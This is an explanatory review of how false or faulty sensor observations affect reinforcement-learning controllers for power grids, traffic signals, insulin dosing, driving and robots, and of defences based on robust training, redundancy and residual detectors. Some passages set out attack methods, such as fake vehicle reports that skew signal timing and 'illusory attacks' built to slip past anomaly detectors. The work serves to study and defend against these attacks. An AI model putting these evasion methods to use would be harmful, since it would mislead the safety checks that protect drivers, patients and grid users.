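Changes chosen by an attacker hurt both learned controllers far more than the conventional one. On the smaller grid, the learned controllers outperformed the conventional one without an attack but did much worse than it under attack. This suggests that the weakness came partly from the learned policies, not only from the false data. Small differences in the table mean little because rewards varied widely between test cases, and on the larger grid PPO scored better with random changes than with none.

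In another test on the 6-bus grid, the attacker tried to overload a particular line. False readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery when demand peaked, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 of the test's 24 hours.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues also attacked a learned topology controller. Its average survival time fell from 18 steps to 5, but the controller was already performing poorly before the attack. The results table also contains an error. With random changes, it lists an average of 14 steps and a standard deviation of 495 over 200 runs, which is impossible because step counts can't be negative.

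The team assumed that changes this small would escape the operator's check. They did not require the false readings to satisfy the grid equations, as in the triangle example. That requirement would rule out some of the changes and might weaken the attack.

Ordinary measurement noise did little harm in a newer study. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a local grid with the layout of a real one in northern Germany. The reinforcement learning policy receives measurements from only 10 per cent of the buses. When too much current flows or a voltage leaves its limits, it reduces solar generation, car charging or the use of heat pumps.

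The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent with accurate measurements, and by 98.8 per cent with noise based on the manufacturers' stated accuracy. A separate classifier, which decides whether the policy needs to act, missed 4 violations without noise and 15 with it. Incorrect cable data had a larger effect than noise. A controller trained on a slightly wrong model of the grid reduced the total by 79.6 per cent, and its classifier missed 119 violations. This error is a mismatch between the simulated and real grid, not a fault in the measurements.

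Hoppe and colleagues used random noise that averaged zero, so their result doesn't cover a meter that always reads low or an attacker who changes several readings together.

### How vehicles' reports can set the traffic lights

The simplest traffic signals follow a fixed timetable and don't monitor traffic. Others use sensors in the road to detect waiting cars. A newer design relies on radio messages in which vehicles report their position. A roadside computer works out which lane each vehicle is in, counts the queue, and passes the totals to the signal controller. This saves the cost of road sensors, but a false message can add a car that doesn't exist to the count.

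In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested a fake-report attack on a simulation of a junction in Cologne, using traffic data from the real junction. The learned policy received 16 numbers: the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. Every ten seconds, it chose one of eight combinations of green lights. Training rewarded it for shortening queues and waiting times.

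The attacker controlled the reports for one of the four roads and could only add false vehicles, up to 10 or 20 in each of that road's two lanes. The attacker watched the road and the signals, then trained a copy of the policy to help choose the false reports. The table shows the average waiting time across the junction.

| Reports | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
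|---|---|---|
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Numbers chosen with the copied policy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds. The attacker didn't need the copied policy, because always reporting the longest possible queue did at least as much damage. This attack is therefore more plausible than attacks on driving policies that need a carefully calculated error for every input.

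When the attack added up to 10 false vehicles per lane, the controller raised the attacked road's share of green time from 46 to 66 per cent. The average wait on that road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average wait on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A driver could therefore use the attack to get through the junction faster.

Saleh and colleagues trained five more policies, and the smaller attack raised the average wait under these policies from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the result doesn't depend on one badly trained policy. All the tests used a single junction, and the results may differ where the queue at one signal reaches the next.

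Whether one attacker could create ten false vehicles per lane depends on how the roadside computer receives its data. If a single device reports the total for a road, the attacker needs to compromise only that device. If the computer counts individual vehicles, the attacker has to invent several identities (a Sybil attack). Digital signatures would stop false identities that lack valid keys, but not false reports signed with stolen keys.

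Several real drivers could also cooperate to mislead a traffic signal's controller. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) simulated vehicles that sent false information to shorten their own journeys. They saved more time by coordinating their false reports than by sending them independently, but the benefit shrank as more vehicles joined.

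### Are conventional traffic signals safer?

A fixed timetable doesn't use reports, so false ones can't affect it. In the Cologne simulation, though, it produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds, longer than the learned controller's wait under either attack. Saleh and colleagues don't explain how well the timetable suited the traffic, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The learned controller was slower than the timetable, with an average wait of about 56 seconds, only under an unrealistic attacker who could change every input in either direction.

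Signal controllers that accept vehicle reports can be attacked even if they don't use reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues list an earlier attack on one such controller, I-SIG. The vulnerability in these cases comes mainly from trusting the reports, whereas in the voltage-control experiment, the learned policies performed much worse than a conventional controller did with similarly false data.

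The Cologne policy could choose only combinations of lights that don't send traffic into conflict. A false report could cause long queues and delay an ambulance caught in them. But it couldn't turn two conflicting lights green, however wrong it was, because the list of permitted actions didn't include that combination.

Most research on learned traffic control has been done only in simulation, according to *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026). In one exception, learned controllers have set variable speed limits, a related task, on a motorway near Nashville. That deployment doesn't show how a learned traffic signal would handle false vehicle reports on a real road.

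### What a glucose sensor measures

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), too little insulin leads to high glucose and long-term health damage, while too much can cause a coma or death. A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading about every five minutes and usually sends it by short-range radio to a phone or an insulin pump. A dosing policy typically receives recent readings, past insulin doses and sometimes the size of the next meal.

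The sensor sits just under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in the blood. Glucose takes time to move between the two, so the reading lags blood glucose by several minutes. If the lag is 10 minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) per minute, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high. A person whose blood glucose is 75 then appears to be at 95, well above 70, the usual threshold for low glucose.

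Glucose sensors can also give false readings when glucose is steady. Lying on the sensor can squeeze fluid away from it and produce a false low, often during sleep. Some medicines interfere with certain sensors and cause false highs, and a manufacturing fault can make readings too high or too low.

| Error | What the policy receives | Likely effect on insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Lag while glucose falls | A reading that is too high | Too much, because the policy cuts the dose too late |
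| Lag while glucose rises | A reading that is too low | Too little at first, because the policy increases the dose too late |
| False low | A low reading when glucose is normal or high | Too little |
| False high | A high reading when glucose is normal or low | Too much |

A falsely high glucose reading is usually more urgent because a pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given, and a dose keeps working for hours. A falsely low reading usually allows more time, but a prolonged lack of insulin is also dangerous, particularly in type 1 diabetes.

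Feedback can't correct a constant sensor error, as with the car that read every gap 20 metres too long. If a controller holds the glucose reading at 110 mg/dL and the sensor reads 60 too low, the true level is 170. If the sensor reads 50 too high, the true level is 60, which is dangerously low, even though the controller's record shows 110.

### How far learned dosing has got

Automated insulin pumps in routine use rely mainly on conventional control methods. Researchers have tested learned dosing mostly in simulators of how the body responds to food and insulin. The simulated sensors may be unrealistically good.

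*On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) uses a diabetes simulator modified so that the sensor reading always equals the true blood glucose. This suited a study of the delayed and lasting effects of medicine. But good results with a perfect sensor don't show that a policy can handle a falsely low reading during sleep.

According to *Basal-Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes (T1D) Patients Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), further obstacles to clinical use include the long period of trial and error that learning requires and the difficulty of enforcing safety limits. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes. A small trial can test dosing under ordinary conditions, but researchers can't ethically give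 patients large false readings. Evidence about serious sensor errors will therefore have to come mainly from simulation and accidental faults.

Some designs leave the final decision to a person. In the simulator described in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy recommends insulin or food, and the patient may or may not follow the advice. The patient can therefore reject a strange recommendation if they have evidence, independent of the false reading, that it is wrong.

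### The Abbott glucose sensor correction

In November 2025, Abbott announced a correction for certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States after its own tests found that some could give incorrect low glucose readings. As of 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The notices don't link these reports to dosing by reinforcement learning.

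The FDA warned that falsely low glucose readings over a long period could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. Both responses raise glucose, which would be reasonable if the readings were right but is an error when they are wrong. A false low leads an automatic system towards the same error.

About 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, according to epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings* (2025), and about half of them had probably already been used or had expired. Of the 736 injury reports, 57 came from the United States, and none of the deaths occurred there. The article describes the reports as potentially linked to the defect, so the defect may not have caused every injury.

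FOX 4, a US broadcaster, later reported an FDA count of 860 injuries and seven deaths. In a statement published by FOX 4, Abbott traced the fault to one production line and said it had fixed the cause. The readers and phone apps were working properly, so they displayed the false values the sensors sent. A dosing policy connected to such a sensor would have received the same values.

### Time, independent readings and human oversight

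People's chances of catching a false observation differ across the three systems. The decision intervals in the table come from the Jiangsu prototype, the Cologne simulation and a typical glucose monitor. The times to harm are rough estimates because they depend on the size of the error and the condition of the grid, junction or patient.

| | Power grid | Traffic signal | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
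| Time between decisions or readings | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Time until harm | Often minutes for an overloaded line, seconds in some voltage emergencies | Minutes, as queues grow | Under an hour to several hours |
| Can the controller undo a wrong action? | Often, unless equipment has already disconnected | Usually, at the next change of lights | No, insulin already given keeps working |
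| Independent readings | Many meters linked by physical laws | Road sensors or cameras, where installed | A finger-prick blood test, if someone takes one |
| Human oversight | Operators on duty day and night | Limited at any one junction | The patient, who may be asleep |

In this comparison, insulin dosing is the most exposed to an ordinary sensor fault, because it often depends on a single sensor and a large dose can't be taken back. A grid failure could affect far more people, but a false grid reading has to agree with many other readings to go undetected. Traffic signals may be the easiest to deceive, since a crude false report works as well as a calculated one, but the fixed list of safe light combinations limits the damage.

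Human oversight helps most when people have information that the controller doesn't. A grid operator whose screen shows the same false estimate that the controller receives has no obvious reason to overrule the policy. The people with faulty Abbott sensors made their own treatment decisions, but they relied on false readings. A finger-prick test could have warned them because it measures glucose independently of the sensor.

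## Does training on corrupted observations make a policy robust?

Training on corrupted observations usually makes a policy more robust to the kinds of errors it trained on, but protects it less reliably against other or larger errors. Developers can add random sensor faults to the simulator, penalise the policy for changing its action after a small change in the observation, train it against an adversary that learns to deceive it, or give it a memory of past readings. Many recent methods combine several of these.

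### Random faults in the simulator

The simplest approach changes the simulator and leaves the learning algorithm as it is:

1. At the start of each run, the software picks faults that last for the whole run, such as a constant bias in a distance sensor.
2. At every step, it adds fresh noise and sometimes blanks out a reading.
3. The policy acts on the corrupted readings, while the simulator calculates the next state and the reward from the true state.

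The algorithm then maximises:

average over faults f of [return when the policy acts on f(s)]

Here f(s) is the observation that fault f produces from the true state s.

Average reward gives little weight to rare faults. If a crash lowers the reward by 100 points and one run in a thousand has a fault that always causes a crash, preventing those crashes raises the average by only 0.1 points. Developers can correct for this by making faults far more common in training than in reality.

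Training can't supply information that the sensors don't provide. Suppose a cruise controller trains on gap readings biased by up to 20 m in either direction and has no other source of distance. It can't determine the bias in a given run, so the safest policy it can learn is to keep an extra 20 m behind every car, even when its sensor is accurate.

### A walking robot and a racing drone

In 2022, Miki and colleagues showed that this kind of training can work outside a simulator. They trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground using a map of terrain heights from its depth sensors, which snow and tall grass can make inaccurate. A teacher policy first learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with the exact heights. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher while receiving deliberately corrupted heights, some noisy and some shifted as if the whole map were out of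 place. The student also had a memory and readings from the robot's joints, so it could rely less on the map when those readings conflicted with it. The student controlled the real robot, which completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

Swift, the racing drone that beat human champions in 2022, was trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers flew it on the real track and used an external tracking system to measure the errors in its position estimates. They then added a statistical model of those errors to the simulator and trained Swift further in it. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, but its developers warned that it could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in its training.

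Swift's developers measured the errors they trained on, whereas Miki and colleagues had to choose a wide range of plausible ones. Measuring gives more realistic errors, but only for conditions the developers have already flown in. Both projects dealt with ordinary sensor errors, not attacks.

### A penalty for changing the action

Random faults rarely hit the inputs to which a policy is most sensitive. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed searching for those inputs during training and penalising the policy for its response. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in their 2021 paper, the penalty is based on the largest change in the action that any allowed observation can cause:

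training loss = ordinary loss + κ × average over s of [largest difference between π(s) and π(o), for o in B(s)]

Here π(s) is the policy's choice of action after a correct observation, π(o) is its choice after a false one, and B(s) is the set of observations within the perturbation budget. The weight κ (kappa) sets the strength of the penalty.

For each state in a training batch, the software looks for the observation that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. It can search by following the network's gradients, but this may miss the worst observation. It can also use a simplified version of the network (a convex relaxation) to calculate an upper limit on the change. This limit always covers the worst observation but may overstate its effect.

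The penalty reduces the quantity in the 2020 paper's bound on lost reward, but it doesn't depend on what happens after the action. In the earlier example of an agent that crosses a grid close to a trap, the route itself is the weakness, and an agent with a smoother network would still take it.

### A learned adversary

To make the policy avoid such routes, Zhang and colleagues trained it against an adversary that takes later consequences into account. The training alternates between two steps:

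1. Freeze the policy and train the adversary to lower the policy's reward. The adversary sees the true state and chooses an error, which the software cuts down to the perturbation budget.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the policy on the false observations.

The aim is a policy with the best possible result against its worst adversary ν:

maximise over π, minimum over ν, of [average return when π acts on ν(s)]

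The table shows average rewards in four simulated walking and running tasks, first without an attack and then under the most harmful of six types of attack. All the policies were trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and those in the last two columns also have a memory.

| Task | No defence | Penalty | Learned adversary | Adversary and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
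| Two-legged walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Four-legged ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Two-legged runner | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

A negative score means the attack made the robot move backwards. The combination scored highest under attack in every task, although its lead for the walker was negligible. The penalty mattered most for the ant, which has 111 inputs compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots, so an attacker has more numbers to change. The team trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the results.

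### A memory of past readings

Zhang and colleagues gave a policy a memory of past observations and actions by using an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them with each new reading. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps, so it could learn which earlier readings help identify the true state.

In the grid with traps, a controller with only eight memory states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. But the adversary was fixed, so it could not respond to the new controller.

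Memory alone did little to protect the policy. When the team trained an LSTM policy without an adversary, it scored 784, 1,259, −513 and −886 under attack in the table's four tasks, about as badly as with no defence. Without false readings in training, the network isn't rewarded for learning to correct them.

A developer can also train the memory explicitly to estimate what is missing. In Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, the network learns to reproduce demonstrated actions and to reconstruct the observation from its memory:

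training loss = action error + λ × reconstruction error

The weight λ sets how important the reconstruction is. The policies first learned by imitation, then improved through reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks when the software randomly replaced readings with zeros.

| Task and policy | All readings | 80% of readings | 50% of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
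| Slide a plate, with memory | 95% | 45% | 9% |
| Slide a plate, without memory | 46% | 24% | 1% |
| Press a handle, with memory | 82% | 62% | 7% |
| Press a handle, without memory | 39% | 20% | 1% |
| Close a drawer, with memory | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| Close a drawer, without memory | 64% | 55% | 37% |

According to the paper's summary, the method keeps up to 80 per cent of its best performance with half the readings. That is true of the drawer task, but success on the other two tasks fell below 10 per cent. The memory policies were also far better at those two tasks when every reading was available, so part of their advantage was unrelated to missing data. Noronha and Liang add that their short training may have produced weaker policies than the method can achieve.

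### Training against collisions

An adversary rewarded for lowering a driving policy's score might just make the car slow down, because the score usually depends on speed as well as safety. Two recent driving methods therefore reward the adversary only for collisions. This makes the game general-sum, meaning that the two sides' goals are not exact opposites.

Both studies use reinforcement learning for the driver and the adversary, and simulate a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The policy receives the car's speed and heading and the position and motion of up to six nearby vehicles, then sets the car's acceleration.

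Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, call their method IGCARL. At each step, the adversary chooses the acceleration it wants the car to make. The software then searches for an error, within the budget, that brings the driver's action as close to that acceleration as possible. The driver learns with two constraints:

maximise: return − λ₁ × (danger − limit₁) − λ₂ × (action change − limit₂)

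The danger term is the adversary's estimate of how likely the driver's action on a correct observation is to cause a collision. While under attack, the driver might learn habits that would be unsafe in normal traffic, and this term discourages them. Like the earlier penalty, the action-change term compares the driver's actions on correct and false observations. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise whenever the driver exceeds the corresponding limit.

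The table shows collision rates. The constrained version of SAC limits collisions in training but doesn't train on false observations, whereas DARRL does.

| Perturbation budget | PPO | Constrained SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 58.7% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.5% | 83.3% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 92.3% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

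The paper reports that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent. This is a relative gain. At the largest budget, the rate rose from 68.2 to 87.2 per cent, or by 19 percentage points. At the smallest budget, IGCARL had no advantage, and ordinary SAC crashed in only 0.6 per cent of runs.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced criticality-aware training, or CARRL. In CARRL, the adversary also decides when to attack, and can do so at most five times in a run of up to 30 steps, so it has to learn which moments are dangerous. Because attacks are rare, the software stores attacked and normal steps separately and fills each training batch with equal numbers of both. The limit on action changes applies only to the attacked steps.

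| Perturbation budget | PPO | Constrained SAC | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

Wei and colleagues report a collision rate at least 22.66 per cent lower than that of every other method. The figure matches the gap in percentage points at the largest budget, where the rate fell from 61.33 to 38.67 per cent, a relative reduction of 37 per cent. At a budget of 0.05, the gap was 46 points.

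The comparison methods performed inconsistently across the two studies, even though the studies share some researchers and used the same manoeuvre. Without an attack, DARRL, one of these methods, completed 98.5 per cent of turns in the IGCARL study but 81.7 per cent in the CARRL study. A poorly trained comparison method makes a new method look better, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

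### Losing a camera during a task

More recent work on real robots deals with cameras that stop working. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, used reinforcement learning to train a drone with one to four depth cameras, mounted in random directions, to fly around obstacles. The software merges the images into one view of the surroundings. A second input, a validity mask, marks which directions the cameras currently cover. The policy also has a memory.

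During training, the camera arrangement changed only between flights. The table compares how often simulated drones crashed or reached the goal when a camera failed mid-flight and when they started with one fewer camera. The remaining flights ran out of time.

| Cameras at the start | No failure | One camera fails | One camera fewer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% crashed, 87% arrived | 15% crashed, 74% arrived | 13% crashed, 78% arrived |
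| 3 | 6% crashed, 91% arrived | 10% crashed, 85% arrived | 9% crashed, 87% arrived |
| 4 | 4% crashed, 94% arrived | 5% crashed, 92% arrived | 6% crashed, 91% arrived |

The sudden failure therefore did little extra harm, and most of the loss came from the smaller field of view afterwards. In one real flight, the team switched off a camera and at the same moment switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned until the working camera faced the goal, and flew on. The real flights were demonstrations, so they don't provide a crash rate.

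The mask helped only when the network also learned to reconstruct the view and the mask. Policies without the mask reached the goal in 76 per cent of simulated flights. Adding the mask alone reduced that to 66 per cent, while adding both the mask and the reconstruction training raised it to 88 per cent.

A two-armed robot provides evidence from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, noticed that robots trained with several kinds of input tend to rely almost entirely on their cameras. Their method works as follows:

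1. Measure how much of the network's attention goes to the camera images, the written instruction and the motor currents.
2. Blank out whichever input gets the most attention, in up to 60 per cent of the training examples.
3. Add a term to the objective that favours spreading attention evenly.
4. Phase out the blanking towards the end of training.

The team tested six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug, five times each. In the camera-loss test, all three cameras had a 10 per cent chance of going blank each time the robot planned its next few movements.

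| Training | Cameras working | Intermittent camera loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but results for single tasks are unreliable. For example, the robot pulled out the plug more often with failing cameras than with working ones. Random dropout also lacked the term that spreads attention, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the method mattered most.

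### Does robustness carry over to other defects?

Both camera studies tested missing images, which the software either marked as missing or replaced with zeros. A frozen camera would be different, because the drone's mask would still mark its old image as valid. In simulation, Suh and colleagues' robot arms failed more often with frozen images than with black ones, so success with blank images is weak evidence that a policy can handle frozen ones.

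The drone did tolerate some constant errors. Rehberg and Alexis gave the software slightly wrong information about how each camera was mounted. Performance held up when a camera's sideways direction was off by up to 9 degrees or its position by up to 4 cm (both figures are calculated from the ranges in the paper). A drone can cope with a small misalignment by staying farther from obstacles.

Memory helps when false readings contradict earlier ones, so it wouldn't help the car that reads every gap 20 m too long.

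In a test with random noise, IGCARL's actions changed less than DARRL's, but the test didn't count collisions. Steady actions don't guarantee safety. In another test, which used small calculated errors, the TD3 policy had the steadiest actions of the comparison methods, but it crashed in 77 per cent of runs under the full attack at a budget of 0.05.

Wei and colleagues tested CARRL against an adversary that could attack at every step instead of five times. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower than that of a version trained on constant attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5 per cent lower. Since CARRL had fewer crashes and fewer arrivals, more of its cars must have failed to finish the turn in time. This is safer than crashing, but it could still leave a car stopped in a junction.

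### The cost when sensors work correctly

Robust training often makes a policy slower or less precise in normal operation. Without an attack, the action-change penalty roughly halved the two-legged runner's reward, from 7,117 to 3,632. Combining the penalty with a learned adversary and a memory reduced the loss to 13 per cent. Too strong a penalty can stop a policy from responding to real changes. With the largest penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried, the hopper's reward without an attack fell to 1,436, less than half its usual level.

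Whether the cost is worthwhile depends partly on how often errors occur. If the worst attack affected a share p of the runner's episodes, the average rewards would be equal when:

7,117 × (1 − p) − 660 × p = 3,632 × (1 − p) + 3,028 × p

This gives a p of about 49 per cent, so the penalty raises the average only if attacks affect at least that share of episodes. For the combined method, the same calculation gives 15 per cent. These thresholds come from a task whose reward mainly measures running speed, and they would be lower if a failure could injure someone.

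Neither CARRL nor PPO had any collisions in the test without an attack, but CARRL drove at an average of 11.0 m/s, compared with 13.0 m/s for PPO. Passengers would therefore travel 15 per cent slower on every trip in exchange for the extra protection. Slower driving may also explain part of CARRL's advantage under attack, because it leaves more time to correct a mistake. IGCARL was only about 4 per cent slower than PPO.

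The drone policy trained to handle many camera arrangements crashed in 5 per cent of simulated flights across eight of them, slightly more than the 3 per cent for policies trained specially for each one. The two-armed robot, by contrast, lost most of its successes after training with random dropout, even when its cameras worked. Targeted dropout kept its total about the same, but the robot failed all five attempts to close a zipper, which it had managed three times after ordinary training. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make precise grasping harder, although they haven't shown that this was the cause.

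### Do stronger attacks undo the protection?

A better attack can reveal that a defence was weaker than it seemed. When Zhang and colleagues used a new learned adversary to attack policies trained with their 2020 penalty, the ant robot's reward fell to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the most harmful earlier attack. The other three robots' rewards fell by 5 to 21 per cent. The policies still did much better than undefended ones.

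Training against a weak attack can be worse than no defence. One earlier method trained policies on observation errors calculated from their own reward estimates. Under the strongest attacks, these policies scored 291 on the hopper task and 733 on the walker task, while policies without robust training scored 636 and 1,086.

A defence can also fail suddenly as the error grows. CARRL's collision rate rose from 4.4 to 38.7 per cent when the error budget increased from 0.05 to 0.07. If the software scales distances of up to 200 m to values between 0 and 1, these budgets allow errors of 10 m and 14 m. A developer who tested only up to 0.05 would have had no warning of the increase in collisions.

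The tests of IGCARL may not have found the worst errors. The policy's collision rate was 25.5 per cent at a budget of 0.03 but 12.8 per cent at 0.05. Every error allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so the worst attack on the same policy must be at least as harmful at 0.05. Either the team trained a separate policy for each budget, or the adversary at 0.05 missed attacks that would have caused more collisions.

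The driving studies by Fan and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues measured collisions mainly with the kind of adversary used in their own training, so they show how well the policies resist that kind of adversary. In a harder test, another team would train new adversaries against the finished policy, as Zhang and colleagues did to test their own earlier method. Even if those attacks failed, a harmful error could still exist within the budget, and ruling that out would require a formal guarantee.

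## Can a wrong observation be caught or contained in operation?

Training can't rule out every harmful error, so developers also add protection that works while the policy is running. Detection means noticing that an observation is wrong, and it works best on sudden errors that contradict other evidence. Containment means limiting the harm from errors that nobody has noticed. It can only cover errors up to a size that the developer assumes in advance, and it often makes the machine slow down or stop.

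### Redundancy and voting

If two sensors measure the same gap, software can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value, which is 41 m for readings of 40, 41 and 60 m. As long as two of the three readings are correct, the middle value stays within the range of those two, however wrong the third is.

This protection is much weaker when sensors fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a journey. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. If fog or a shared software error also disables all three on one journey in 10,000, that chance is more than 30 times as high.

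Sensors of different types are less likely to fail together, but their readings are harder to compare. A radar that filters out stationary echoes will miss stopped cars that a lidar detects, even when both work as designed. Message authentication doesn't show which reading is right, because a wrong reading can carry a valid tag.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Software can also compare a sensor's reading with a prediction of that reading, as the drone autopilot PX4 does with GPS. As in the power-grid check, the difference is called the residual.

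Suppose a car approaches another at 10 m/s and receives a gap reading every 0.1 seconds. If the last reading was 40 m, the next should be about 39 m. A reading of 59 m is obviously wrong because its residual, the difference between the reading and the expected value, is 20 m. If the sensor freezes and repeats 40 m, the residual is only 1 m, which could be noise.

To catch small errors that persist, engineers add them up. One common method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), updates a running total at every step:

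total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + size of residual − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 m and an alarm when the total reaches 5 m. It leaves out noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Defect | Residual at each step | Alarm | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 20 m | 20 m, once | Immediately | 20 m |
| Freeze | 1 m | After 1 second | 10 m at the alarm |
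| Drift of 1 m per second | 0.1 m | Never | 20 m after 20 seconds |
| Constant bias of 20 m from the start | 0 m | Never | 20 m |

A smaller allowance would catch slower drifts, but noise would set off more alarms. The check also misses some frozen readings. In the earlier braking example, the readings froze while both cars were driving at the same speed, so the predicted gap would stay at 40 m and match the frozen reading until the crash.

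For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn to make the predictions. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, built simple detectors that compare observations with a model of how the system moves. The detectors caught the strongest existing attacks with high probability in a range of simulated tasks. Under one attack, the cart in the pole-balancing task CartPole appeared to jump sideways, which a real cart couldn't do.

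### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still raise too many alarms, because it checks so many observations. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of correct observations, it raises 36 false alarms an hour.

Real defects are much rarer than false alarms. If a defect occurs every 1,000 hours and the detector always catches it, there are 36,000 false alarms for every true one. A driver would soon ignore the warnings, and a car that stopped for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it.

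Requiring three alarms in a row before issuing a warning helps if false alarms are independent. The chance of three consecutive false alarms is then one in a billion, or about one false warning every 28,000 hours, and the extra checks delay a true warning by only 0.2 seconds. But false alarms tend to cluster, because a reflective tunnel wall or an unusual vehicle may confuse the detector for several steps. If each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, there will still be four or five false warnings an hour.

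### False observations that follow the expected dynamics

An attacker can also design false observations to pass these checks. Suppose a road is blocked on a third of journeys and clear on the rest. An attacker who always reports the opposite would make it appear blocked on two thirds of journeys, and the change would eventually show up in the records. If the attacker instead reports the road as clear whenever it is blocked, and as blocked on half of the journeys when it is clear, it still appears blocked on a third of journeys. The records then look normal, although two thirds of the reports are wrong.

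Franzmeyer and colleagues use an example with the same structure to explain illusory attacks. In it, the policy's expected reward is 1 without an attack, 0 when the observation is always wrong, and 1/6 under the undetectable attack. The attacker therefore has to do less damage to avoid detection.

For a task with many steps, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a false starting situation that is as common as it would be without an attack.
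2. Watch which action the policy takes.
3. Calculate how the false situation would develop after that action, and report the result.

The attacker feeds the policy a realistic simulation of a run that isn't happening. In CartPole, the policy can receive observations of a balanced pole while the real pole falls over. A controller can't expose the attack by making a small test movement, because the simulation responds to that movement too.

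In a perfect illusory attack, the policy's sequence of observations and actions has the same probability distribution as in normal operation, so no detector that relies on this sequence alone can do better than guessing. Some tasks don't allow a perfect attack, so researchers also trained attacks that permit a small statistical difference from normal operation.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 1,000 episodes per condition. The policies used a recent anomaly detector combined with a CUSUM rule set to a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. The detector caught older attacks almost every time but caught illusory attacks very rarely. The older attacks did more damage when nobody responded to the alarms, but illusory attacks did the most when every detected attack was counted as having failed.

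Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily recognised the older attacks as suspicious, but their judgements of normal and illusory videos did not differ statistically significantly. With only ten people, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

To detect such an attack, the software needs information that the attacker doesn't control. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose "reality feedback channels", observation channels protected against interference. In a car, a wheel-speed sensor on a separate cable might serve as one.

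Illusory attacks are also hard to carry out, because the attacker needs to know the true state, the policy's actions and the system's dynamics, and has to control every reading that the detector compares. An attacker who can deceive only a car's lidar, for example, can't keep its radar consistent with the false picture. The experiments were all run in simulation, so they don't show that anyone could do this to a real vehicle.

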